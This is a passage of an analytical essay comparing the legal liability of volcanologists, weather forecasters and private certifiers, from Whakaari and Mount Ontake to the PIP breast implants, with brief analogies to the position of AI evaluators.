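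Judge Thomas started from a fine of 90,000 New Zealand dollars and took off 20 per cent for the guilty plea and another 20 per cent for GNS's clean record and cooperation. That left 54,000 dollars, against a maximum of 500,000. GNS pointed out that the money would come from its budget for public work, but Thomas thought it was more important to hold public bodies to account.

The offence did not contribute to any of the 22 deaths. No GNS scientist or contractor was on the island on 9 December, and the last GNS trip had been several days earlier. A negligence claim would have failed because the offence harmed no one. Under the New Zealand Act, however, a business commits an offence by exposing people to a risk of harm, so the prosecutor did not have to prove that the missing information had caused any injury. Prosecutors therefore avoid the question of causation that was so difficult in L'Aquila,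 which makes laws of this kind a more realistic threat to expert organisations than manslaughter charges.

### The owners' successful appeal

Three brothers, Andrew, James and Peter Buttle, ran Whakaari Management, the company that leased the island. By 2019 it was earning close to a million dollars a year from licences to tour companies. The court dismissed the charges against the brothers during the trial but convicted their company in October 2023 for not obtaining an expert assessment of the risk to visitors. It fined the company $1,045,000 and ordered it to pay victims $4,880,000 in reparation.

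The High Court of New Zealand quashed the conviction in February 2025. Justice Moore held that a company has the relevant duty only if it actively manages or controls the workplace in a practical sense. Whakaari Management had given other businesses access to bare land and did not direct what they did there. Its licences required the tour companies to monitor the danger and take independent advice, but Moore thought it wrong in principle to base a duty on those conditions, because a landlord who had set no conditions would then have escaped liability.

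Even if the company had owed the duty, Moore would have found no breach, because it was reasonable for the company to rely on the emergency management group, which had the expertise and a legal obligation to assess the hazard. But he accepted that the assessment might have made a difference. If the owners had been obliged to obtain one from GNS, they would have seen the risk of an eruption rising before 9 December.

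The information existed, and a court thought it would have mattered. In 2012, the owners' company told the tour companies that GNS could provide risk assessments for guided tours, but neither the tour companies nor the owners took up the idea. Tourists could go without the detailed findings even if nobody hid them, because the organisations that could have asked for them relied on one another and the tourists did not know they existed.

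### Must experts share what they know with the people at risk?

After these rulings, GNS had a duty to discuss its findings with a pilot waiting beside the crater lake, because of his contract with GNS. No court had held that it owed the same duty to a tourist standing next to him, who faced the same danger.

There is a decent argument for a wider duty. GNS had already set its exclusion zones, and publishing them would have taken little effort. Tourists who learned that volcanologists kept away from part of the crater might well have wanted to keep away too. A map made for trained scientists doing particular tasks could mislead other people, but GNS could have addressed that by explaining who the map was for.

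The stronger objection is that if every internal assessment created a duty to every possible visitor, a cautious lawyer would advise an agency to write fewer assessments, or vaguer ones. Moore's point about the responsible landlord also applies here. A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem. An agency would have to publish any restriction it imposes on its own staff at sites open to the public, but it would not be liable for every estimate behind the restriction.

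Like GNS, an AI evaluator could know more than it publishes. For instance, it might limit what its own contractors may do with a model while publishing little about the reason. The contractors would have a stronger claim than the public to be told that reason. The evaluator may also be less free than GNS was to share what it knows, since a developer may have redacted the details.

The prosecutions also hampered monitoring. GNS had kept instruments on Whakaari under a free, unwritten agreement with the owners. After WorkSafe laid its charges, the owners' company withdrew permission, and at the time of Moore's judgment GNS could no longer visit the island or maintain its equipment there.

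### The rulings on Mount Ontake

Mount Ontake, a popular hiking mountain in central Japan, erupted shortly before noon on 27 September 2014, killing 58 people and leaving five missing. The Japan Meteorological Agency, which sets the country's volcanic alert levels, had kept the mountain at level 1, which was labelled "normal" at the time.

Under the agency's written criteria, 50 or more volcanic earthquakes in a day was one of several grounds for moving to level 2. Its instruments recorded 52 on 10 September and 85 the next day. Five low-frequency earthquakes, which can precede an eruption, followed between 14 and 24 September. On 25 September, a participant at the agency's weekly review pointed out that satellite positioning stations around the mountain seemed to have moved outwards by up to seven millimetres, as they would if it were swelling. The reviewers decided that this might be noise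 and left the level unchanged.

Bereaved relatives and injured hikers sued the national government and Nagano Prefecture under a law that makes the state pay for harm caused by an official's negligence. The plaintiffs eventually numbered 32 and claimed 376 million yen, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths*.

In July 2022 the Matsumoto branch of the Nagano District Court found that agency officials had breached their duty of care by keeping the mountain at level 1 without properly considering data that may have pointed to an eruption. It particularly criticised how they handled the possible swelling on 25 September, which they had discussed for about 15 to 20 minutes. But the families lost on causation, because the court thought the authorities would not have restricted access to the summit in time even if the officials had raised the level.

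The date of the breach was decisive here. The families argued that the agency should have moved to level 2 by early on 12 September, which would have given local authorities two weeks to close the summit area. A breach on 25 September left them two days. The families also argued that hikers could have learned of a higher level at the trailhead or from a mountain hut and turned back without a formal closure. That argument seems right for someone who would have read the notice and gone home, but a court would have needed evidence about each hiker, as in L'Aquila.

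The Tokyo High Court dismissed the appeal in October 2024 and overturned the finding of fault. In the judgment published by the Courts of Japan, the judges accepted that volcanic warnings exist partly to protect the lives of the particular people near a crater, not merely to inform the general public. But they left the choice of alert level to the agency's expert discretion. A decision would be unlawful only if it exceeded the permitted limits and was markedly unreasonable.

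Under that test, the written threshold of 50 earthquakes a day was not decisive, because a note beside the criteria described them as a guide to be weighed with other data. Ontake had passed 50 a day in 1988 and 1992 without erupting, and had reached 164 before its small eruption in 2007. The agency had also emailed outside experts on 17 September that it did not plan to raise the level unless the activity changed further, and none objected. One professor testified that the email had made him uneasy but that he had not known enough to argue with it.

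The judges accepted that the agency could well have moved to level 2 after the discussion of 25 September. But they held that a warning must rest on observations that lead scientists to expect a dangerous event, and that being unable to rule out swelling did not count as observing it. How long officials had spent on the question did not matter in itself. Because the court found no fault, it did not need to decide causation.

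The court's deference is reasonable for a decision made with poor data about a volcano that rarely erupts, but its account of what a warning requires is less convincing. The current heading of the agency's criteria for level 2 refers to the "possibility" of an eruption affecting the area around the crater. If warnings start at a possibility, the agency ought to give some weight to one that scientists have noticed and cannot exclude, particularly when the mountain is full of hikers. The judges thought the number of hikers could hardly affect the level, because the system already assumes that people may be near the crater. That makes sense if the level only describes volcanic activity, but in Japan it also governs access.

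The claim against Nagano Prefecture failed in both courts. The prefecture had left a seismometer at the summit out of order, but the law only required local governments to try to provide monitoring equipment, and the judges found no duty to individual hikers to keep the seismometer working. The families took the case to Japan's Supreme Court, where it was still pending in September 2025, according to Particle.news' *Otaki Marks 11 Years Since Mount Ontake Eruption With Memorial*.

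After the eruption the agency deleted the note that had called its criteria a guide. The families argued that this showed the threshold had always been binding, but the High Court said a revision made in hindsight could not settle what the old rule had meant. The agency has since tightened the threshold too, and 50 earthquakes in any 24 hours or 100 over ten days now meet it, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準の主な変更点* (2025). Nagano Prefecture's *噴火を契機とした御嶽山の火山防災対策* records that a government working group also recommended replacing the label "normal" with a reminder that the volcano is active.

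These changes probably mean more false alarms at Ontake, and they would make a future failure to raise the level harder to defend. AI developers face a similar choice when they specify which test results would trigger extra safeguards. A firm threshold is more useful to outsiders than one described as a guide, but it is also easier to sue over. A private evaluator could not count on the deference that the Tokyo judges gave to an agency exercising statutory powers.

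### Warnings that cost too much or came too late

Volcanologists had learned long before these cases that a false alarm could ruin a career or a town's tourist season. In 1976 La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began emitting steam and ash, and the authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people for over three months. Some scientists believed they had found fresh magma in the ash, which would have pointed to a far more dangerous eruption. The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff insisted that steam alone was driving the explosions and that the evacuation was unnecessary. No large eruption came and nobody died. By then Tazieff had lost his post after a bitter public quarrel with Claude Allègre, the head of his institute in Paris.

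A resident named Rodes sued the French state over the evacuation. In 1983 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the prefect who ordered it had acted lawfully in view of the danger. The case concerned the prefect's conduct, while the scientists carried on their own dispute in newspapers and committees.

In May 1982, after strong earthquakes and a rise in the ground near the Californian ski resort of Mammoth Lakes, the US Geological Survey issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three grades of warning. The Los Angeles Times broke the story before local officials had heard from the scientists. House prices and tourism fell, and residents blamed the agency. The volcano did not erupt, and the following year the agency abandoned the three grades. Local officials built a second road out of town, the Mammoth Scenic Loop, as an escape route.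 No court is known to have held the geologists liable, as one would expect when the losses were almost entirely financial.

In October 1985, geologists in Colombia circulated a map that showed the town of Armero in the path of mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz. Critics called it alarmist, and officials were reluctant to pay for an evacuation that might turn out to be unnecessary. On 13 November, as ash fell on Armero, local radio urged people to stay calm. Hours later, with the town still not evacuated, an eruption melted part of the ice on the summit, and the resulting mudflows killed about 23,000 people, most of them in Armero. The geologists' map had been right, and survivors later brought claims against the Colombian state over how officials had responded to it, with little success.

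## Why do lawsuits over weather forecasts usually fail?

In the Ontake case, the Tokyo judges asked whether the agency's choice of alert level was markedly unreasonable. American courts usually dismiss claims over federal weather forecasts without asking whether the forecast was reasonable, because the discretionary function exception bars damages claims against the federal government over judgments that involve policy. Private forecasters don't have this immunity, so they depend on judges' reluctance to hold broadcasters liable to their whole audience, and on contracts and insurance.

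### The broken buoy on Georges Bank

Shortly before noon on 21 November 1980, two lobster boats, the *Fairwind* and the *Sea Fever*, left Hyannis in Massachusetts for Georges Bank, a fishing ground about 100 miles offshore. Their captains had listened to the National Weather Service, the federal forecasting agency, which predicted good weather and was still predicting it when the boats arrived at about 11 pm. The first gale warning came at 5 the next morning. By then the boats were already in a gale, and they could not head home because the wind was blowing from that direction.

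Later that morning the agency forecast winds of up to 50 knots, while the captain of the *Sea Fever* was seeing winds of 70 to 80 knots and waves of at least 30 feet. The *Fairwind* capsized and sank. Three of its crew died, and the fourth spent almost two days on a life raft. A crewman on the *Sea Fever*, Gary Brown, went overboard and died too.

The representatives of three of the dead men sued the government over a weather buoy on Georges Bank, which sent hourly readings of wind speed and direction when it worked. A passing ship had apparently hit it that August, and by early September its wind readings were so erratic that the agency stopped giving them to forecasters. Nobody told the fishermen that the readings were missing. Officials planned to replace the buoy in January. Both buoys they considered as replacements drifted away, and the only one recovered needed work.

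The families had unusually good evidence of causation. A meteorologist who reconstructed the storm testified that forecasters had put its centre 90 to 150 miles from its true position, and that with wind readings from the buoy they would have issued a storm warning at 10.39 pm. The captain of the *Sea Fever* testified that if he had heard such a warning, he would have turned round and reached port safely. In L'Aquila and at Ontake, the courts had to guess what most of the victims would have done.

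In *Brown v. United States*, the trial judge, Tauro (1984), believed both witnesses and held the government liable, but not merely because the forecasters were wrong. An earlier suit over drowned seamen, *Chanon v. United States* (1972), had failed on that point. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas accepted that the government had to take care with its forecasts, but found that they had been reasonably accurate when the government issued them.

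Tauro also accepted that the government did not have to forecast the weather or put a buoy on Georges Bank. But its staff had met fishermen to encourage them to follow the forecasts every day, and small boats had begun working that far out partly because the forecasts had improved. Tauro reasoned that once the fishermen relied on the system, the government had to maintain it with reasonable care. The official in charge of the buoy had left it broken for the autumn without asking whether anyone was available to repair it.

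Tauro's best argument was that the government could not negligently remove a safety net "without reasonable notice" to people who risked their lives in reliance on it. Captains who didn't know that the Georges Bank readings were missing couldn't weigh the added risk and decide, for example, to stay closer to shore in November. Telling them would have cost very little, so the government could not easily have blamed a tight budget for its silence.

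### Why the families lost on appeal

A federal appeal court, the First Circuit, reversed the judgment in 1986. Judge Bailey Aldrich thought Tauro's reasoning was too broad, because the government offers every service for somebody's benefit and its users rely on it. If their reliance were enough to create a duty of care, the exception would protect the government only from people who did not use its services.

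Aldrich also refused to treat the buoy as a special case. The government had given the fishermen a forecast, and the buoy was one source of data for it. If courts could find the agency negligent for lacking a buoy, they could also find it negligent for having too few buoys, slow computers or not enough staff. Congress had kept such spending decisions for itself and its agencies. Weather forecasts often fail, and Aldrich thought that if even a small proportion of the people harmed could find a persuasive expert, the cost to the government would be "both unlimited and intolerable".

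Aldrich's answer to the argument about silence was less convincing. He held that the government's policy of not announcing changes in the data behind its forecasts was itself a protected choice. He called the policy highly reasonable because publishing such details would invite courts to examine how the agency worked. That is a fair objection to announcing every change, but the families were asking for one more entry in the Notice to Mariners, a bulletin the government already used to tell sailors about things like the loss of an important navigational aid.

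Pettine, one of the other judges in *Honour Brown v. United States*, had doubts about the result. He called Tauro's opinion "provocative, well-reasoned" and wrote that he felt constrained to reverse it. In an earlier case about a small buoy marking a sunken wreck, the same court had refused to judge whether the government's marker was adequate. Pettine thought the government could still be liable for neglecting a particular component that people relied on directly. But the fishermen had relied on a prediction that combined many factors, and no court could say which of those factors were necessary to keep the prediction up to standard.

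Oddly, this distinction means the families would have had a much better case if the agency had kept broadcasting false wind readings from Georges Bank. The agency sometimes broadcast readings from individual buoys, and fishermen trusted them because they came from the location itself. The families lost partly because the agency had stopped broadcasting the Georges Bank wind readings without explanation.

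### Was there a choice, and was it about policy?

The exception comes from the Federal Tort Claims Act, the 1946 law that lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence. Sailors' claims fall under a different statute, but courts read the same exception into it. The exception protects discretionary decisions "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so it covers even careless ones. The same rule would apply to a claim over a federal AI institute's work.

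Since 1988 the Supreme Court has required judges to ask first whether the government employee had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed exactly what to do, the exception does not apply. If the employee did have a choice, judges must then ask whether it was the kind of decision the exception exists to protect, one based on social, economic or political policy.

In 1991, the Supreme Court made it easier for the government to show that a decision was based on policy. When an agency's rules leave a decision to its employees, judges now presume that it was. The Department of Justice's brief in *Lewis v. United States* explains that judges ask whether the decision could have involved policy considerations, regardless of what the employee actually had in mind. Under this test, it would hardly matter that the official responsible for the Georges Bank buoy never asked about repairs.

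The Eleventh Circuit's *Monzon v. United States* (2001) shows how the test applies to a warning. In May 1998 Cirelda Monzon drowned near Fort Matanzas in Florida while trying to rescue her daughter from a rip current. The Weather Service did not routinely publish information on rip currents at the time, though it mentioned them in two general outlooks that day. It was testing whether it could predict them from the county beach patrol's observations. That afternoon it told the patrol that its experimental model suggested more rip currents were coming. The first distress call came about ten minutes later, and nobody had passed the information on to Monzon.

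Her husband's claim failed on both questions. The law gave the Secretary of Commerce, who oversaw forecasting, broad freedom to decide how to issue warnings, and no rule required a warning about rip currents. The Eleventh Circuit also thought that such decisions involved policy, because warnings cost money and an agency can issue too many of them. In support, it cited a tornado case in which a judge had described the Weather Service's "don't overwarn" policy of trying to detect as much severe weather as it could while keeping its false alarm rate as low as possible.

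The risk of over-warning is a good reason for judges to be cautious, because a court hears about the afternoon when somebody drowned but not about the afternoons when a warning based on the same model output would have emptied the beach unnecessarily. But the judges did not require evidence that anyone at the agency had weighed the risk of a false alarm that day. Their point about the cost of warning individual visitors is also weak, because the agency had already contacted the beach patrol.

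In 2009, the same court ruled against the claimants in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States*, despite a stricter rule. A small plane had crashed in southern Georgia in March 2003, killing both pilots. Its owner and insurer blamed severe clear-air turbulence that forecasters had not predicted. Under a Weather Service instruction, a warning to pilots "will be issued" when severe turbulence occurs or forecasters expect it.

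The government conceded that forecasters had to issue a warning once they had identified severe turbulence. But the court held that identifying it was a matter of judgment, because a meteorologist has to weigh a range of data to tell severe turbulence from moderate. No forecaster had concluded that the turbulence was severe, so the duty to warn never arose.

The trial court at first allowed a claim that the agency failed to pass on a warning. According to the government's lawyers, Kagan, West and colleagues, in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States*, the court dismissed this claim only after the owner and insurer conceded that nobody had forecast severe turbulence. The government can therefore be liable if a forecaster recognises a danger and forgets to report it, but not if the forecaster never recognises it. An AI developer's safety policy could have a similar gap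 if it required safeguards only after the developer had determined that a model was dangerous.

The court treated both setting a threshold for turbulence warnings and applying it as policy decisions, which is hard to accept in full. Deciding how bad turbulence must be before pilots get a warning is a policy decision because a lower threshold means more false alarms, but a meteorologist who misreads the data against an existing threshold has made a technical mistake. One practical defence of the court's approach is that separating the two would require a trial about how the forecaster read the data, and the exception is meant to avoid such trials.

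### Where the immunity ends

The exception does not protect an employee who breaks a mandatory rule. In a 1995 case, *In re Glacier Bay*, a ship had hit a rock missing from a federal nautical chart. The appeal court let the claim go ahead because the government's surveyors had not followed their agency's requirements.

Agencies can avoid this risk by writing their rules as advice. The diver in *Lewis* developed the bends off Florida, and the Coast Guard boat that picked him up carried no oxygen. Coast Guard guidance recommended giving oxygen, where available, to divers with the bends, but the service's search and rescue manual stated that few of its procedures were mandatory. The courts dismissed his claim. Japan's meteorological agency benefited similarly from the note that called its earthquake threshold at Ontake a guide.

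The government may also be liable for carelessly operating a service that people rely on. The leading case is *Indian Towing* (1955), in which a tug and its barge ran aground after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go out. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it had led sailors to depend on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. The government had not raised the discretionary function exception, which weakens the case as a precedent, but the Supreme Court later explained that failing to maintain the lighthouse had involved no permissible policy judgment.

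In *Huber*, the Coast Guard promised navigational help to a sinking vessel, then failed to monitor the radio channel it had told the crew to use and apparently forgot about them. An appeals court held that the exception did not apply. In a separate case, the Eleventh Circuit held the government liable for a negligent aircraft inspection.

Tauro thought the broken buoy was like the dark lighthouse. Aldrich disagreed, because the government had told sailors in a published list that the light was working, whereas nobody had told the fishermen that forecasters were receiving wind readings from Georges Bank. In his view, the government in *Indian Towing* had created a danger by misleading people, while the Weather Service had only given a worse forecast of a danger it did not create. Judges disagree on where this line falls. The Second Circuit held in 1985 that once the Coast Guard had marked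 a hazard with one buoy, it had to mark the hazard properly, even if that took two or three.

The difference between a false statement of fact and a wrong prediction therefore matters. Aldrich stressed that the government had not misstated any fact to the fishermen. Claims over false statements can still fail because the Tort Claims Act bars claims for misrepresentation, but Tauro explained that this bar mainly concerns financial losses. So someone injured after relying on a false report of current conditions has a better claim than a trader who lost money on it.

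This distinction is harder to apply to a nautical chart, because a printed depth looks like a fact. In March 1996 the tanker *Limar*, which needed nearly 34 feet of water, scraped the bottom of Boston Harbor where the government's chart showed 35 or 36 feet. Its owner and operator said the accident cost more than $800,000.

Torruella (2003) explained in *Limar Shipping Ltd. v. United States* that the owner and operator lost because they had attacked two decisions that the exception protected. The chart's depths came from a survey by the Army Corps of Engineers, which had followed its own manual. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which drew the chart, required more closely spaced measurements in its own surveys. But no rule made the Army follow NOAA's standards or stopped NOAA from using the Army's survey. Both agencies had chosen how to spend limited budgets. If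 the owner and operator had shown that NOAA used the survey carelessly, for example by copying a depth wrongly, *Indian Towing* might have helped them.

Torruella added that a prudent captain would not rely on a chart alone. Silt can change a harbour's depth, the chart carried a notice telling mariners to check other sources, and Massachusetts law required a ship like the *Limar* to take on a local pilot. The Fifth Circuit reasons instead that courts condemn shipowners for sailing without an up-to-date chart, so the government must prepare charts with care. This seems closer to how people behave, because a captain who checks several sources still relies on each of them. But the *Limar* would not have been an easy case even under that reasoning, since the pilot had come aboard without a chart and was working from his own knowledge of the survey results.

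### What protects private forecasters

In *Bad Weather?*, Klein and Pielke (2002) warned the growing private forecasting industry that government immunity does not cover it. But a company that broadcasts to the public may still owe its audience no duty of care. In *Brandt v. Weather Channel, Inc.* (Paine, 1999), a federal judge in Florida considered the death of a man who drowned after rough weather threw him from a friend's fishing boat. According to the complaint, he had checked the Weather Channel that morning and seen no forecast of bad weather or warning to small craft. The suit sought at least $10 million.

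The judge dismissed the lawsuit without a trial. He reasoned that if viewers could sue over a forecast, so could farmers who had planted crops, builders who had poured concrete and families who had gone to the beach. Drivers might sue over traffic reports. He added that such liability would discourage broadcasters from exercising their constitutional right to free speech. The dead man also had no contract with the channel, since he was only a viewer.

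Paine's weakest argument was that nobody should be liable for getting a weather forecast wrong because a forecast is, in a phrase he quoted from Aldrich, a "prediction of indeterminate reliability". Aldrich was explaining why courts should not decide how a public agency spends its money, which has little to do with a television company. An uncertain prediction can also be made carelessly. Klein and Pielke point out that courts know how difficult it is to predict whether a patient will be violent, but still expect psychiatrists to take reasonable care when making that prediction. The size of the audience is a better reason for protecting the Weather Channel, because one mistake could otherwise lead to claims from thousands of strangers.

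A paying client has a stronger claim than a viewer. Klein and Pielke expected courts to ask whether the forecaster had acted as a reasonably prudent meteorologist would, whether the client had relied on the forecast, and whether the forecast had contributed substantially to the loss. In 2002 they found no published decision on a client's claim over an inaccurate forecast. In the closest case, an adviser on frozen orange juice trading accused a forecasting firm of inventing low temperatures for the orange groves to manipulate the market. The court rejected the accusation because the firm had nothing to gain from misleading its own customers.

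A contract that caps a client's claim gives a forecasting firm only limited protection, because courts read such caps narrowly and are often hostile to them when the harm was intentional or reckless. Klein and Pielke preferred professional insurance, which also pays for a defence. They advised firms to test their forecasts rigorously, to gather evidence of their skill, and to tell customers plainly that forecasting is imprecise. A firm that exaggerates its accuracy to win business makes itself easier to sue. The industry could also lobby for statutory immunity, as others have since proposed for AI verifiers, but Klein and Pielke thought it might be too early for that.

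### Criminal law in Brazil and Spain

Even a false alarm can lead to prosecution, at least in principle. Klein and Pielke cite reports that Brazilian authorities considered charging a television forecaster with "sounding a false alarm" after the cold, driving rain the forecaster had predicted for New Year's Eve never came.

In Spain, a criminal inquiry into the floods of 29 October 2024, which killed about 230 people in the Valencia region, has focused on the officials who received the forecasts. The national weather agency, AEMET, had warned two days before the floods of a 70 per cent chance of torrential rain, and had issued a red alert, its highest, by 7.30 am on the day, according to ABC News' *Flood survivors say regional Spanish officials waited too long to warn them*. At 1 pm the regional president, Carlos Mazón, announced that the storm would weaken by 6 pm. The regional government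 did not send a mass alert to people's phones until 8.11 pm, when water was already rushing through towns.

In March 2025 the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz, placed the region's former interior minister, Salomé Pradas, and a former emergencies official, Emilio Argüeso, under investigation for negligent homicide. Ruiz wrote that officials had the information but ignored it, failed to understand its significance, or failed to make the decisions they were responsible for, Reuters reported. According to ARA's *The DANA judge indicts the former Minister of the Interior*, she called the phone alert late and erroneous, and noted that the University of Valencia had suspended all its activities because of the forecasts.

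The forecasters and river monitors still had to defend their work. Mazón's administration blamed the national government, and a group acting for some of the victims asked Ruiz to investigate the president of the authority that monitors the region's rivers. A police report also criticised the information from official agencies, but Ruiz rejected its conclusions in July 2025. She found that AEMET had sent the emergency centre accurate rainfall data in real time, and she again refused to investigate the river authority's president, according to ARA's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025). Her reasoning resembles that of the L'Aquila appeal court, which separated the scientists' analysis from the authorities' job of informing the public.

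Mazón's announcement at 1 pm resembles the reassurance De Bernardinis was responsible for in L'Aquila, but it has not led to charges. Ruiz asked the region's high court to investigate Mazón, arguing that Pradas and Argüeso could not be the only ones to blame. In March 2026 the high court unanimously refused because it saw too little evidence of criminal responsibility, El Cronista reported. The inquiry was still open that October, when Ruiz found clear signs that deaths in La Torre had been avoidable and ordered more evidence to be gathered, according to Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes* (2026).

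## When have private inspectors and certifiers been held liable?

Courts have held private inspectors liable mainly when someone was injured by something dangerous that the inspector's approval had put into use. Claims over damaged goods or lost money have been much less successful. Like private weather forecasters, private inspectors have no government immunity, so judges must decide whether an inspector owes a duty to people who never hired it.

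The owner or maker of a ship, an implant or a dam brings in an outside body to examine it and usually pays for the examination. Strangers rely on the findings. AI evaluators are in much the same position, although METR takes no fee from AI developers.

An inspector who depends on a client's money has a reason to please that client. The usual reply is that inspectors also need good reputations. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) sets out the theory that an auditor with many clients would lose more by covering up for one of them than that client is worth. But one client's fees can grow too large to risk, outsiders may never find out that the auditor failed, and some firms attract business by being accommodating. Scholars disagree about how far the threat of lawsuits should make up for these weaknesses.

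### Injuries and lost money

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Although the Restatement is not a statute, courts in most states follow its section 324A, which covers physical harm to third parties caused by a carelessly performed service.

Take the geologist whom the quarry company hired to monitor the rock face. Section 324A applies if she should have recognised that her work was necessary to protect the villagers. If she then did it carelessly and the rock fell on them, they can recover in any of three situations:

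- Her carelessness increased the danger, for instance because her report led the quarry to take down a barrier.
- She had taken over a duty that the quarry itself owed the villagers.
- The villagers were hurt because they or the quarry relied on her, for instance because the quarry stopped making its own checks.

Courts often interpret these conditions narrowly. An inspector who overlooks an existing crack has not necessarily made it more dangerous, and one who provides an extra check has not necessarily taken over the owner's duty. Many claims therefore depend on whether someone relied on the inspection. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware let an injured man sue Underwriters' Laboratories, a private testing body, for approving the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded. Two years later a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes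 that carried the magazine's seal of approval. The publisher had encouraged people to trust the shoes and profited from doing so, though it had not made or sold them.

Courts limit liability much more strictly when someone loses only money because of a careless statement. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet that reported a net worth of more than a million dollars for a New York rubber importer that was actually insolvent. They supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. One lender, Ultramares, relied on the balance sheet and lost its money.

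New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim against an accounting firm in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), but let a fraud claim go to trial. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", since anyone might rely on a balance sheet to lend any sum.

Section 552 of the Restatement extends liability a little further. A professional who carelessly supplies false information for use in business is liable to the people it is meant for, including a limited group the professional knows the client will pass it to. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the information was meant to influence. An accountant who knows that a bank will use the figures to decide on a loan may have to compensate the bank, but not a stranger who later sees the figures and buys shares. New York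 still requires something closer to direct dealings between the accountant and the lender.

Cardozo's fear of indeterminate liability applies less when people are injured, because a hazard such as a falling rock can hit only a limited number of houses. But a certified product can reach hundreds of thousands of people, as in the breast implant litigation.

### A sunken cargo and a crashed plane

Two English cases from the 1990s show that liability can depend heavily on the kind of harm. In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a ship carrying lead and zinc from South America, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor inspected it for Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), a Japanese classification society. Classification societies are private bodies that check ships against their own safety standards, and a ship without their approval struggles to find affordable insurance or customers.

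The surveyor recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, which would have meant unloading the cargo at great expense. After the owners objected, he changed his mind and let the ship continue with temporary welding. The welds cracked a day after it sailed, and the ship sank within a week, with no loss of life.

The lost cargo was worth more than $6 million, but the law capped the shipowners' liability at about $500,000. The cargo owners sued NKK for the rest. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the claim by four votes to one, even though it assumed that the surveyor's carelessness had caused the loss.

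Lord Steyn, writing for the majority, applied a three-part test: the harm must be foreseeable, the parties must be closely enough connected, and it must be "fair, just and reasonable" to impose a duty. He was willing to assume that the cargo owners met the first two parts, and decided the case on fairness.

Shipping already had a system for sharing such losses. The law limited what shipowners paid, cargo owners insured the rest, and premiums reflected both. Lord Steyn expected NKK to pass the cost of any liability on to shipowners, who would then lose the benefit of that limit. He also gave weight to the role of NKK, a nonprofit that worked for safety at sea and carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. He feared that classification societies facing such claims would become defensive and sometimes refuse to survey the ships that most needed it.

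Lord Lloyd, who dissented, treated the case as one of ordinary physical damage. The surveyor knew that the ship was fully loaded, and anything that sank the ship would sink the cargo. Lord Lloyd did not see why a contract between the shipowners and the cargo owners should excuse a third party's carelessness. He also pointed out that nobody had produced evidence about what extra insurance would cost or who would pay for it. He was right that the majority was guessing about the effects on the industry. But cargo owners could easily insure against the whole loss, so the case was largely about which insurer should pay.

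Three years later the Court of Appeal considered a case about a light aircraft its owner had built from a kit. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), an inspector had approved the construction and certified the plane as airworthy, and an association had issued its certificate of fitness for flight. The propeller did not match the gearbox, and the plane crashed and injured a passenger. The passenger sued the owner, the inspector and the association.

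The inspector and the association relied on *Marc Rich* to argue that they owed the passenger no duty, but the court held that they did. Lord Justice Hobhouse thought it would be "remarkable" if the law did not protect passengers whom a careless certifier had foreseeably put in danger. He said that *Marc Rich* was irrelevant to personal injury and that courts should not reopen settled duties by appealing to vague ideas of fairness.

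The decisive difference between the two cases is that the passenger was hurt, while the cargo owners lost goods they could insure for their full value. The cases were alike in other respects. The plane could not legally fly without its certificate, and the *Nicholas H* could not in practice have sailed against the surveyor's advice. NKK and the flying association both served the public interest, the association by certifying planes on behalf of the aviation regulator.

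If a sailor had drowned on the *Nicholas H*, his family would probably have had a good case over the same survey and welds. An inspector whose job is to keep people alive should expect to be liable to them before anyone else, though the difference in treatment may look arbitrary.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to some 300,000 women worldwide. It told regulators that it used an approved medical gel, but filled most of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. In 2013, a court in Marseille sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

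PIP was by then insolvent, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German inspection company that had certified it. European law required implant manufacturers to hire a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has approved to check medical devices before they go on sale. TÜV Rheinland had examined PIP's design documents and approved its quality system, meaning its procedures for making and checking the implants. That approval allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on them. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory regularly but announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before they came.

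TÜV Rheinland argued that it had been hired to assess a quality system, not to test implants, and that PIP had deceived it too. A patient who saw the CE mark could easily have assumed that someone independent had examined the product. Langenbucher calls this kind of mismatch an expectation gap and worries that it could draw AI certifiers into lawsuits over matters they never agreed to check.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed in 2012 and claimed 40,000 euros from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes, it would have seen that PIP was not using the approved gel. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the European rules required.

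In February 2017, the Court of Justice stressed that the manufacturer bears the main responsibility, but accepted that a notified body can also be liable (Wery, 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*). A notified body has no general duty to monitor the manufacturer, but if there are signs that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The court left the conditions for compensation to each country's law.

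This rule is sensible for honest mistakes, but it protects poorly against fraud. A manufacturer that hides the evidence well also hides the signs that would oblige the certifier to investigate. Unannounced visits and comparisons of purchases with output are most useful before anyone suspects a problem.

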